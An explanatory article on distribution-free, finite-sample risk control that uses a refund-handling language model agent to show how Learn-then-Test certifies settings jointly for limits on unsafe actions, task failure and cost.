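# Distribution-free finite-sample guarantees for several risks of a learned agent

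## What does a guarantee on several risks promise?

Distribution-free risk control is a family of statistical methods that use a limited number of recorded trials to tune a trained system so that its failure rate stays below a limit the user sets in advance. The methods do not require knowing how the system works inside or assuming that the data follow a bell curve or any other known shape. Much of the early work dealt with one kind of failure at a time, such as a medical classifier missing a disease. An agent, a system that takes actions through software or machinery, can fail in several ways at once, and whoever runs it will usually want limits on all of them together.

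### An agent with three ways to fail

For example, a language model agent might handle refund requests for an online shop. It can use software tools to look up orders, issue payments and send emails. Before it changes anything, it computes a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold λ, the agent acts alone; if not, it hands the request to a member of staff. A run lasts from the customer's request to the final result, and the shop scores every run in three respects.

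| What can go wrong | Loss for one run | Risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe action | 1 if the agent pays the wrong account or breaks another safety rule, otherwise 0 | α₁ = 0.05 |
| Task failure | 1 if the request is still unresolved at the end, otherwise 0 | α₂ = 0.20 |
| Cost | computing and staff costs divided by $20, with anything above $20 counting as 1 | α₃ = 0.30 |

A loss scores how badly one run went in one respect, here as a number between 0 and 1. A risk is the expected value of a loss over the distribution of runs. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, the risk is the long-run share of runs that go wrong, so the first limit allows unsafe actions in at most 5% of runs. The third limit allows an average cost of up to $6. The threshold λ is the setting, and adjusting it changes how the trained agent behaves. A setting can also be a list of numbers, such as a threshold and a cap on tool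 calls. R₁(λ), R₂(λ) and R₃(λ) denote the three risks at setting λ.

Reducing one of these risks can increase another. A higher λ sends more requests to staff, which can only lower the rate of unsafe actions by the agent and will usually raise the cost. Task failures may move either way, because staff solve hard cases but also have a queue. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a system where several language models discuss a question and then answer it or defer. When the allowed error budget doubled, the share of questions answered on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, rose from 32.8% to 65.6%, while accuracy on those questions fell from 97.9% to 95.1%. A risk also needs a denominator. Wrong answers rose from 2.1% to 4.9% of the questions answered, but from 0.7% to about 3.2% of all questions. In the refund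 example, the denominator is all runs, including those that staff take over.

To choose λ, the shop collects n held-out runs with known losses, called calibration data, and uses them only to choose and certify a setting. For each request, it records the confidence score, what the agent did in a test copy of the shop's systems, and what happened when staff handled the same request. From these records, it can calculate all three losses at any threshold.

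Trying many settings on these runs and deploying the one with the best scores gives no guarantee, because the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose the shop compares 20 versions of the agent, each on its own batch of 200 runs, and every version has a true unsafe-action rate of 6%, which exceeds the limit. Each version should produce about 12 unsafe runs. The probability that a given version produces 6 or fewer, a measured rate of 3% or lower, is 0.041 by the binomial formula. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − 0.959²⁰, or about 57%, so the shop would more often than not deploy an agent that appears to be well within the limit but exceeds it. When settings are tested on the same calibration runs, their errors are correlated, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection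 From Tuning to Guarantees*, add that the problem is worst when data are scarce.

### Two kinds of guarantee

A high-probability guarantee on m risks has the form

P( R₁(λ̂) ≤ α₁ and … and R_m(λ̂) ≤ α_m ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where λ̂ is the setting that the method picks and δ is the error level, the allowed probability that a certified setting breaks a limit. For any fixed λ the risks are plain numbers, unknown but not random. The random part is λ̂, since another month's calibration runs might have led to another choice. The probability therefore runs over the draw of the calibration data, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*, define it; they suggest 10% as a representative δ. Imagine many shops with the same agent and the same kind of customers, each with its own calibration runs. With δ = 0.1, at most one shop in ten, in the long run, ends up with a certified setting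 that breaks any of the three limits.

The "and" in the formula means that the guarantee covers all the limits jointly. Three separate guarantees at δ = 0.1 would allow up to a 30% chance that at least one limit breaks, because the failures may fall on different calibration sets. The joint guarantee caps that chance at 10%.

An in-expectation guarantee has no δ. It states that

E[ L_j(λ̂) ] ≤ α_j for every j from 1 to m,

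where L_j(λ̂) is the loss of type j on the next run. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) spells out that the expectation covers all n + 1 data points, so it averages over the calibration draw as well as over the run to come. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives the version for several losses: one rule for choosing the setting must meet every limit on average.

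An in-expectation guarantee can hold even when a particular shop exceeds the limit. Suppose that four in five calibration sets lead to a threshold with a 2% rate of unsafe actions, and that one in five happens to contain too few hard cases and leads to a laxer threshold with a 17% rate. The average is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.17 = 0.05, which exactly meets the 5% limit. But the shop calibrates only once. If it drew one of the unlucky sets, about 1,700 of its next 10,000 runs will include an unsafe action, rather than the 500 that the limit suggests. Further runs will not lower this rate, because the threshold stays the same. The method would not satisfy a high-probability guarantee at δ = 0.1, because it exceeds the limit on 20% of calibration sets and that guarantee allows at most 10%.

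Measured scatter can be much smaller than that. In *Conformal Risk Control*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, using 1,000 calibration images and a limit of 0.1 on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the risk had a mean of 0.0987 and a standard deviation of 0.0114. The mean was just under the limit, but if the results follow a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded it, mostly by a percentage point or so. Some of that scatter comes from measuring each risk on only 781 images. Whether the overshoot matters depends on how much harm is done by missing an extra one percent of polyp pixels.

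The high-probability guarantee also doesn't limit how large the risk can be when it exceeds α. The risk is at most α on at least a share 1 − δ of calibration sets and could be as high as 1 on the rest, so the average risk is at most (1 − δ)α + δ = α + δ − αδ. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, derives this bound for sets of predicted answers, and the same argument applies to any loss between 0 and 1. With α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the average is 0.145, nearly three times α. Conversely, by Markov's inequality, an average risk of at most αδ ensures that the risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. To get the high-probability guarantee at 0.05 this way, the shop would have to keep its average risk at or below 0.005.

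A vendor that calibrates separately for hundreds of customers might reasonably accept the average, because overshoots and undershoots balance out across them. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, instead consider a single customer, a hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its assistant releases to fail an automatic check. They argue that an average over hospitals is the wrong target, since the contract concerns this hospital's own stream of answers.

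### What the guarantees assume

"Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds whatever the distribution of runs, and however good or bad the agent is. It still assumes that the distribution stays the same between calibration and deployment. "Finite-sample" means that the guarantee holds at the actual number of calibration runs, not only in the limit of infinite data. The textbook error bar lacks this property. For a rate p̂ measured on n runs, it is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). After 30 runs without an unsafe action, this gives 0 ± 0, an interval that contains only a rate of zero. Yet an agent with a true rate of 5% would complete 30 runs without an unsafe action about 21% of the time.

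The most important remaining assumption concerns how the runs relate to one another. *Learn then Test* assumes that the calibration runs are independent draws from one distribution, and its risks describe deployment only if deployment runs come from that distribution too. The in-expectation guarantee needs only exchangeability, which means that the joint distribution of the runs does not change when their order changes. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Requests that the shop draws at random, without replacement, from a fixed pile of old tickets are also exchangeable, even though each draw changes what remains in the pile. Exchangeability is enough for a guarantee on the average because the next run is equally likely to take any place among the n + 1 runs, so the calibration runs are a fair sample of what could happen in it. The assumption fails if the shop calibrates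 in spring and deploys in the Christmas rush, or if fraudsters learn what gets past the agent. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) points out that the training data may come from a different distribution, as long as the calibration and test data share one.

The losses must also measure what the user cares about. Khosravi and Huo say that their guarantee holds with respect to the automatic check, and that harms outside its scope need other safeguards. In the refund example, if the reviewer who labels the runs misses one unsafe action in five, a certificate that the labelled rate is at most 5% supports only a true rate of at most 0.05/0.8, or 6.25%.

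The guarantee also requires that the system stay unchanged after calibration. The weights of the hospital's assistant are updated weekly on new local data, so the system that answers questions in June differs from the one calibrated in May. A shop that rents its model from a provider has the same problem whenever the provider replaces the model.

### Single runs and subgroups

A risk is an average over runs, so neither kind of guarantee gives any assurance about one particular run. It may not give much assurance about one kind of customer either. Suppose 10% of refund requests arrive in a language the agent handles poorly, and it takes unsafe actions in 41% of those requests and 1% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.41 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.05, which is within the limit. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical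 example in which a doctor's predictions could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25.

Without further assumptions, no method can give a useful guarantee for every individual input. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem for prediction intervals (ranges meant to contain a numerical outcome) that when inputs vary continuously, any method that meets its guarantee at every input must produce intervals of infinite expected length. This is because behaviour might change abruptly at exactly the input in question, and no finite sample can rule that out. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the mean outcome at a given input. These results are closer to the agent's case because the expected loss on a given request is such a mean.

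A weaker aim is to protect every subgroup above a certain size. If a subgroup makes up a share s of all runs, the overall risk is at least s times the risk within the subgroup. Keeping the overall risk at or below αs therefore keeps the risk in every subgroup of that size or larger at or below α. To promise a 5% limit in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of its customers, the shop would have to certify an overall rate of 0.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do essentially better if it must protect all subgroups of that size, however they are defined. Groups that the shop names in advance are easier to protect, because it can add the risk in each one to the list of m risks.

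### Certifying nothing

Some agents have no setting that meets every limit. If the shop hands all requests to staff, the agent takes no unsafe actions, but at $9 a request the cost risk is 0.45, above its limit of 0.30. With a single risk, a fully cautious setting often serves as a fallback. *Conformal Risk Control* assumes that such a setting exists and returns it when the data don't support a less cautious one. With several risks there may be no fallback, so a method that always returns a setting cannot keep a high-probability guarantee for every agent. *Learn then Test* may therefore abstain by returning no setting. Abstaining satisfies the guarantee because the shop then deploys nothing based on the certificate.

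A method must also abstain when data are scarce. Suppose the shop fixes one threshold in advance and sees no unsafe action in 40 runs. An agent with a true rate just above 5% would produce 40 clean runs with probability about 0.95⁴⁰, or 12.9%, which is more than δ = 0.1 allows. The certificate requires at least 45 clean runs, since 0.95⁴⁵ is 9.9%. The 0.5% limit that would protect every tenth of the customers requires 460.

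Much of the protection comes from these refusals to certify any setting. Suppose a method certifies every setting whose measured risk falls below a common cut-off, and the shop deploys the certified setting with the lowest measured risk. A naive search would have picked the same setting, so the two procedures differ only when nothing is certified. A comparison by Farzaneh and Simeone therefore calls for caution. In their test on images of clothing, the naive choice broke a limit of 0.2 in 53% of test runs and the certified choice in 3%. Yet both rules, as described, pick the same setting whenever certification succeeds, and it succeeded easily in the one calibration run that Farzaneh and Simeone report in full, where the measured risk was 0.161.

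The error level δ bounds the probability of a false certificate across all calibration sets, including those that end in a refusal. If an agent has no acceptable setting, every certificate it receives is false, and the guarantee only makes such certificates rare. A developer who recalibrates on fresh data until a setting passes loses this protection, because over ten attempts at δ = 0.1, the chance of a false certificate can reach 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

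### Origins

The in-expectation guarantee comes from conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. It produces sets of candidate answers that contain the true one with a chosen probability, averaged over past and future data. Conformal risk control extends this guarantee from missed answers to other losses. The older high-probability guarantee goes back to the tolerance regions of the 1940s, sets that contain, for instance, 90% of future points with probability 99%. Seldonian algorithms, from reinforcement learning, build high-probability limits into the training of the policy itself. Bates and colleagues generalized tolerance regions to risk-controlling prediction sets, which limit any one risk that falls as the sets grow. Angelopoulos and colleagues then removed the requirement that the risk move in one direction and the restriction to a single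 adjustable number. Their method, Learn-then-Test, treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis to test, which made it possible to limit several conflicting risks jointly.

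## How does Learn-then-Test certify a setting for one risk?

Learn-then-Test starts after training. The "learn" in its name refers to the training, and the "test" refers to a batch of hypothesis tests that use the calibration data to find acceptable settings. For a single risk, here the refund agent's rate of unsafe actions with a limit of α = 0.05, the procedure of Angelopoulos and colleagues has four steps.

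1. Before looking at the calibration data, the user lists a finite grid of candidate settings λ₁, …, λ_N. The shop might list the 100 thresholds 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00.
2. Each setting λ_j gets a null hypothesis, which is the statement that a test tries to refute. Here it is H_j: R(λ_j) > α, meaning that the setting breaks the limit.
3. From the losses on the n calibration runs, the user computes a p-value p_j for each hypothesis. A small p_j means that losses this low would be unusual if the setting did break the limit.
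4. A correction for multiple testing determines which p-values are small enough to reject their hypotheses. It must keep the family-wise error rate, the probability of rejecting at least one true hypothesis, at or below δ. The settings whose hypotheses it rejects form the certified set Λ̂.

The user may deploy any setting in Λ̂. If Λ̂ is empty, the method abstains.

### Why the guarantee covers the whole certified set

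Call a setting bad if its risk exceeds α. The shop doesn't know which settings are bad, but the list of them is fixed and doesn't depend on the calibration draw. H_j is true exactly when λ_j is bad, so certifying a bad setting means rejecting a true hypothesis. By step 4, the probability that this happens anywhere on the grid is at most δ. Therefore

P( R(λ) ≤ α for every λ in Λ̂ ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This completes the proof, apart from showing that a suitable correction exists. Because the guarantee covers every setting in Λ̂ at once, the user can go back to the same calibration runs and pick, say, the certified threshold with the lowest average cost. The guarantee still holds for that choice because, with probability 1 − δ, Λ̂ contains no bad setting. Using the same data twice in this way would normally bias the result.

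The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which rejects H_j when p_j ≤ δ/N. A valid p-value for a true hypothesis falls at or below δ/N with probability at most δ/N. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is no more than the sum of their probabilities, and there are at most N bad settings, so the family-wise error rate is at most N × δ/N = δ. This bound holds even when the p-values are dependent, which they usually are because they all come from the same runs.

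For the 20 versions of the agent with a true unsafe-action rate of 6%, the naive comparison had a 57% chance of a misleadingly good score. With δ = 0.1, Bonferroni requires p_j ≤ 0.005, so a version passes only if it has 2 or fewer unsafe runs in 200. The chance that any of the 20 passes is about 0.8%. If their true rates were just above 5%, the chance would be about 4.6%, which is less than half of δ.

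Farzaneh and Simeone report every p-value from one calibration run of their clothing-image test. The run used 12 versions of a classifier and 10,000 calibration images, with α = δ = 0.2, so the p-value cut-off was 0.2/12, or about 0.017. Four versions with measured error rates between 0.161 and 0.163 had p-values below 10⁻¹² and passed. Four others, with measured error rates of 0.201 or 0.202, had p-values of 1, since a measured rate above the limit is no evidence that the true rate is below it.

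Bonferroni is needlessly strict when settings behave alike. Thresholds of 0.80 and 0.81 may differ on only one run in 200, so their tests are almost the same, but the correction treats them as two separate tests. Holm's procedure, a standard refinement, compares the smallest p-value with δ/N, the next with δ/(N − 1) and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It can certify more settings than Bonferroni with the same error guarantee. But its first cut-off is the same, so when Bonferroni certifies nothing, neither does Holm. Fixed sequence testing tests settings in an order chosen beforehand, which avoids dividing δ.

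### P-values for losses of 0 or 1

Suppose that k_j of the n calibration runs fail at setting λ_j. The exact binomial p-value is

p_j = P( Bin(n, α) ≤ k_j ) = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k_j.

Bin(n, α) is the number of failures in n independent runs that each fail with probability α, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. The p-value is the chance that an agent whose failure probability is exactly the limit α would fail at most k_j times in n runs.

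To see that it is valid, fix a level u and let k* be the largest count whose p-value is at most u. The p-value falls at or below u only when the agent has k* failures or fewer. An agent exactly at the limit does this with probability at most u, by the choice of k*. A bad setting has a higher failure rate, so it produces such a low count even less often. (If no count has a p-value that small, the probability is zero.)

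In 200 runs with α = 0.05, 5 unsafe runs give a p-value of 0.062, and 6 give 0.124. If the shop fixes one threshold in advance and takes δ = 0.1, it can certify the threshold with 5 unsafe runs but not with 6. So the measured rate must be 2.5% or lower to support a claim that the true rate is at most 5%. The p-value of 0.062 is not the probability that the threshold's true unsafe rate exceeds 5%, because computing that probability would require a prior belief about the agent, and the method uses none.

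When a risk concerns only some of the runs, n counts only those runs. For example, the shop might want to limit unsafe actions among the requests that the agent handles itself. For each threshold, n is then the number of calibration requests that reach that threshold, so n shrinks as the threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this kind of risk on an image classifier that may decline to answer, using 5,000 calibration images and a 15% limit on errors among the answers given. They dropped every threshold that left fewer than 25 answered images.

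### Losses between 0 and 1

The agent's cost loss can take any value from 0 to 1, so the count of failures no longer describes it. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value uses the average loss on the calibration runs, R̂_j, instead:

p_j = min{ exp( −n h(min(R̂_j, α), α) ), e × P( Bin(n, α) ≤ ⌈nR̂_j⌉ ) },

where h(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The function h measures how far the average loss a lies from the limit b. It is zero when they are equal and grows as a drops below b, so the first term shrinks exponentially with the number of runs. Taking the smaller of R̂_j and α makes the first term equal to 1 whenever the average loss exceeds the limit. This term comes from a sharp form of Hoeffding's 1963 inequality. The second term comes from a 2004 result of Bentkus. For independent losses between 0 and 1, the chance of an unusually low total is at most e ≈ 2.718 times what it would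 be for losses of 0 or 1 with the same mean. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up the total loss nR̂_j, which need not be a whole number. Each term is valid on its own, and so is the smaller of the two, because both inequalities bound the same tail probability.

Suppose 200 runs cost an average of $4.40 each, which is a loss of 0.22 against the limit of 0.30. The first term is 0.039 and the second is 0.019, so the p-value is the smaller, 0.019.

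A simpler form of Hoeffding's inequality gives the p-value exp(−2n(α − R̂_j)²) when R̂_j is below α, and 1 otherwise. For the cost example this is 0.077. Rejecting when this p-value is at most δ is the same as checking that the average loss plus a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is at most α. *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (Angelopoulos, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) uses a test of this form to limit the share of poor items in a list of recommendations. The safety margin does not depend on the size of the losses. With 200 runs and δ = 0.1 it is 0.076, which is larger than the 5% limit on unsafe actions, so a setting would fail the test even if it produced no unsafe actions in any run.

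P-values that use the variance can do better when losses vary little. Farzaneh and Simeone give one based on Bernstein's inequality. If the variance is unknown, they suggest inserting its largest possible value, 1/4, to refine Hoeffding's bound, but the result is weaker than Hoeffding's bound. For a gap t between the limit and the average loss, the exponent becomes 2nt²/(1 + 4t/3), which is smaller than Hoeffding's 2nt².

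### Why the bell curve is not enough

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent draws with finite variance approximately follows a bell curve. It leads to a familiar p-value,

p_j = 1 − Φ( (α − R̂_j) / (σ̂_j/√n) ),

where σ̂_j is the standard deviation of the calibration losses and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. Angelopoulos and colleagues offer it for losses that have no upper bound, where the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula doesn't apply. Its guarantee is asymptotic: the probability that a true hypothesis gets a p-value of u or less falls to u or below only in the limit as n grows. At any given n, the error can be larger, and how much larger depends on the unknown distribution.

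For the record of 5 unsafe runs in 200, the available p-values differ widely.

| Method | P-value at α = 0.05 | Valid at n = 200? |
|---|---|---|
| Central limit theorem | 0.012 | No |
| Exact binomial | 0.062 | Yes, for losses of 0 or 1 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.169 | Yes, for losses from 0 to 1 |
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.779 | Yes, for losses from 0 to 1 |

The bell curve is least accurate far out in its tails, and a correction for many settings relies on those tails. Suppose the shop has 100 calibration runs and 100 thresholds, and Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.001. The normal formula gives a p-value below 0.001 whenever a threshold has at most one unsafe run. But a threshold with a true unsafe rate just above 5% has a 3.7% chance of producing at most one unsafe run, which is about 37 times the permitted error.

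More data reduces the problem for any one distribution, but no fixed n is enough for all distributions. An enormous loss can be so rare that it is usually missing from the sample, and then neither R̂_j nor σ̂_j reflects it. The shop avoids this by counting every cost above $20 as a loss of 1. The certificate therefore applies only to the capped cost and does not limit how expensive the worst runs can be.

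### Risks that do not move in one direction

Each test uses only the losses at its own setting, and the Bonferroni correction does not depend on the order of the settings. The guarantee therefore holds however many times the risk rises and falls along the grid.

Earlier methods needed a monotone risk, one that can only fall as λ rises, because then all the bad settings lie below a single crossing point. A method that starts at the cautious end and moves down can reach a bad setting only by passing that point, so one reliable bound there is enough, however many settings there are. Without monotonicity, bad settings may be anywhere, so Learn-then-Test must correct for testing many settings. It also certifies only settings on the grid. If 0.80 and 0.81 both pass, the guarantee doesn't extend to 0.805.

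Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on MS COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked objects of 80 kinds. A classifier scores each kind, and the system outputs all labels that score at least λ. The loss is the share of these labels that are wrong, and its expected value is the false discovery rate. This risk isn't monotone in λ. Suppose a photo shows a dog and no cat, and the classifier gives "dog" 0.6 and "cat" 0.7. At λ = 0.5, the system outputs both labels, so the loss is 0.5. Raising λ to 0.65 removes "dog" and increases the loss to 1.

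The experiment used 100 random splits, each with 4,000 images for calibration and 1,000 for measuring the result. It set α = 0.2 and δ = 0.1 and tested the 1,001 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001. The lowest certified threshold is usually the most useful, because it outputs the most labels and so misses the fewest objects. Under the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula, a single threshold fixed in advance could pass with a measured false discovery rate of up to about 0.188. Bonferroni over all 1,001 thresholds reduces this cut-off to about 0.175, so at this sample size searching the whole grid lowers it by only a little more than one percentage point.

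### Bounding every setting at once

Uniform concentration, long used in learning theory, is an alternative to multiple testing. It constructs an upper bound R⁺(λ) that, with probability at least 1 − δ, lies above the true risk at every λ simultaneously, including values between grid points. The user can then deploy any setting with R⁺(λ) ≤ α.

Angelopoulos and colleagues derived a new bound of this kind and optimized it carefully, but found it much weaker in practice. In a simulation with a V-shaped risk, 5,000 data points, 1,000 settings and α = 0.2, Bonferroni certified settings as high as 0.56, while the uniform bound certified none. For false discoveries, they found the bound very conservative until n reached about 100,000.

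One reason is that the bound must hold at every setting, although a certificate is wrong only if the bound fails at a bad one. Another is the number of cases the bound has to cover. The losses on m images with 80 possible labels each change only when λ passes one of the scores, so they can form up to 80m + 1 patterns. The proof compares the calibration images with a second, imaginary sample. If each sample has 4,000 images, there can be up to 640,001 patterns, whereas Bonferroni corrects for 1,001 settings.

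How much this matters depends on the limit. In a second MS COCO test with the looser limit α = 0.5, the median image received 5 labels under both the uniform bound and Bonferroni. At the 90th percentile, the count was 12 under the uniform bound and 13 under Bonferroni.

### The smallest useful sample

The minimum of 45 clean runs for a 5% limit is one case of a general formula. A record of n runs without a failure has an exact p-value of (1 − α)ⁿ, so certifying one setting requires (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

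n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

The first term of the Hoeffding–Bentkus formula also equals (1 − α)ⁿ when all losses are zero, so the same minimum number of runs applies to losses between 0 and 1. With Bonferroni over N settings, δ/N replaces δ. With the simple Hoeffding p-value, n must be at least ln(1/δ)/(2α²), which is far more runs when α is small. The table shows the fewest runs that can certify a setting at δ = 0.1 if no run fails.

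| Risk limit α | One setting, exact binomial or Hoeffding–Bentkus | 100 settings, the same with Bonferroni | One setting, simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 45 | 135 | 461 |
| 0.01 | 230 | 688 | 11,513 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 6,905 | 1,151,293 |

Testing 100 settings instead of one triples the number of clean runs required, and testing 10,000 at α = 0.05 raises it only to 225, because the requirement grows with the logarithm of N. It also depends logarithmically on the error level δ. At α = 0.001, even accepting a 50% chance of a false certificate would require 693 clean runs. The limit α has a much larger effect. For small α, the minimum is about 2.3/α, so a limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many runs.

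These are minimum numbers of runs, and a good agent can easily fail a test that short. An agent with a true unsafe-action rate of 2%, well within the 5% limit, completes 45 runs without an unsafe action only 40% of the time. A 200-run test allows up to 5 unsafe runs, and the same agent passes it 79% of the time. At α = 0.05, a test that allows one unsafe run needs 77 runs, and one that allows two needs 105. The shop must choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 45 runs, sees one unsafe run and then extends the test to 77, the chance of certifying an agent just above the limit rises from just under 10% to about 14.5%.

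For rare catastrophic failures, the number of runs needed soon becomes prohibitive. A limit of one in a million requires about 2.3 million clean runs, while 500 clean runs support a limit no lower than 0.46%. At that limit, a shop with 100,000 requests a month could still have about 460 unsafe actions a month. A better p-value can't reduce the number of runs needed, because an agent with a failure rate just above α completes n clean runs with probability of almost (1 − α)ⁿ. Any method that certifies the agent on such a record will be wrong at least that often, unless it assumes more about the agent or the data.

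A shop could instead certify a limit on the rate of a more frequent warning sign, such as an attempted payment to the wrong account that a later check blocks. A few hundred runs may be enough for this. To infer the rate of completed wrong payments, the shop would need separate evidence of how often the check fails.

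## How does one test cover several risks at once?

The refund agent is fit for use only if it stays within all its limits, so a setting counts as bad if it breaks even one of them. For m risks with limits α₁, …, α_m, the null hypothesis for setting λ_j becomes

H_j: R_l(λ_j) > α_l for at least one l from 1 to m.

Angelopoulos and colleagues test this hypothesis by computing an ordinary p-value p_{j,l} for each risk and keeping the largest:

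p_j = max( p_{j,1}, …, p_{j,m} ).

The correction for testing several settings then applies to the p_j exactly as with a single risk. A setting passes only if the evidence is strong enough on every risk.

### Why the largest p-value is valid

Suppose that H_j is true. Then λ_j breaks at least one limit, say limit k. Which limits a setting breaks is a fixed fact about the agent and its customers, so k doesn't depend on the calibration draw. The largest p-value is at most u only when all of them are, including p_{j,k}. Therefore

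P( p_j ≤ u ) ≤ P( p_{j,k} ≤ u ) ≤ u.

The proof requires only that each ordinary p-value is valid, so it holds under any dependence between the losses, whether unsafe runs nearly always fail too or never do. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) give the same argument for all the broken limits together in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*.

The shop can also compute the p-values in different ways, using the exact binomial formula for unsafe actions and Hoeffding–Bentkus for cost. The p-values can come from different sets of runs too. If a person has to label unsafe actions but software records the cost, the shop might measure unsafe actions on 1,000 runs and cost on 10,000.

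The test is strict when an agent breaks several limits. An agent just above two limits, with independent losses, would pass both tests at the 10% level in only about 1% of calibration draws. But this doesn't justify a looser cut-off, because an agent just above one limit and far below the rest could pass in almost 10% of draws. Its largest p-value would nearly always be the one for the broken limit.

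### Why settings need a correction and risks do not

A setting receives a joint certificate only if it passes the test for every risk. A bad setting breaks at least one limit, so it can be falsely certified only if it wrongly passes the test for that limit. Adding tests for other risks can only prevent certificates. Each additional bad setting, however, is another chance of a false certificate. Adding risks may make more of the settings bad, but at most all N can be bad, so Bonferroni's cut-off of δ/N still works.

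The number of risks matters when the shop issues a separate certificate for each, because the chances of a false certificate add up. With two risks, the shop would have to test each at the 5% level to keep the total at 10%. With N settings and m risks, it would need a cut-off of δ/(Nm).

A joint certificate is like the stricter kind of drug trial, in which a drug must show an effect on several outcomes. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, distinguishes these trials from those in which success on any one outcome counts. A drug with no effect typically has a 2.5% chance of appearing beneficial on a single outcome. If success on any outcome counts, that chance rises to about 5% with two independent outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten.

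### A worked example with two risks

The shop now tests three thresholds on the same 1,000 runs, with limits of 5% for unsafe actions and 20% for task failures. The example leaves out cost. Setting A has the highest threshold and sends the most requests to staff, and some tasks fail because of the staff queue. Setting C sends the fewest. With δ = 0.1 and three settings, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.1/3, or about 0.033. The p-values are exact binomial tail probabilities.

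| Setting | Unsafe runs | P-value for the 5% limit | Failed runs | P-value for the 20% limit | Largest p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.0013 | 190 | 0.227 | 0.227 | Not certified |
| B | 34 | 0.0093 | 170 | 0.0089 | 0.0093 | Certified |
| C | 60 | 0.933 | 120 | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.933 | Not certified |

Only setting B passes. Setting A has the fewest unsafe runs, and its measured failure rate of 19% is below the 20% limit, but an agent with a true failure rate of 20% would do at least this well 22.7% of the time. Setting C has very strong evidence that its task failure rate is below the limit, but this can't make up for its unsafe actions, though it could if the shop averaged the p-values.

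A setting passes if it has at most 37 unsafe runs and at most 176 failed runs. Correcting for the two risks as well would lower the cut-off to 0.0167 and the permitted number of unsafe runs to 35. B would still pass, so the needless correction would do little harm here.

### The price in power

Extra risks don't make false certificates more likely, but they make it harder for a good setting to pass. If a good setting passes each of two independent tests 80% of the time, it passes both 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. With three such tests, it passes all of them 51% of the time, and with ten, 11%. To pass two independent tests 80% of the time, a setting must pass each about 89% of the time.

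Dependence between the losses changes these chances of success, though it doesn't affect the proof of validity. If two tests each pass in 80% of draws, they pass together in at least 60% and at most 80% of draws. The rate is 60% when they never fail on the same draw, and 80% when they always fail on the same draws.

One demanding limit usually determines how many runs the shop needs. By the normal approximation, which is adequate for planning though not for the certificate itself, a setting with true risk R has a 90% chance of passing at the 0.033 cut-off when

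n ≈ [ ( 1.83 √(α(1 − α)) + 1.28 √(R(1 − R)) ) / (α − R) ]².

| Risk | Limit α | True risk R | Runs needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task failure | 20% | 12% | about 210 |
| Unsafe action | 5% | 3% | about 960 |
| Unsafe action | 0.5% | 0.3% | about 9,900 |
| Task failure | 20% | 19% | about 15,300 |

The same runs are used for every test, so the shop needs the largest of these numbers rather than their sum. An agent with a 3% unsafe-action rate and a 12% failure rate needs about 960 runs, by which point it will almost certainly pass the failure test. Limits on rare failures usually require the most runs, but a loose limit can require even more when the agent's rate is close to it, as the last row shows.

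Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues limited two risks at once in an experiment with BERT, a language model. The task, MNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three thresholds determined how much of the model's computation to skip. The researchers minimized computation while limiting the accuracy lost on average and the accuracy lost on the worst of the three answer classes. They held the worst-class limit at 0.15 and varied the average limit from 0.025 to 0.2. When the average limit was strict, it determined which settings passed, and the worst-class loss stayed below its own limit. As the average limit rose, the worst-class limit began to determine which settings passed instead.

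To put such a class limit into the same form as the others, they rewrote it as an average over all the data. For a loss L and a group G, the limit E[L | G] ≤ α means the same as

E[ L × 1{in G} + α × 1{not in G} ] ≤ α,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the group limit by the group's probability and adding α × P(not in G) to both sides gives this form. Every example outside the group counts as a loss of exactly α.

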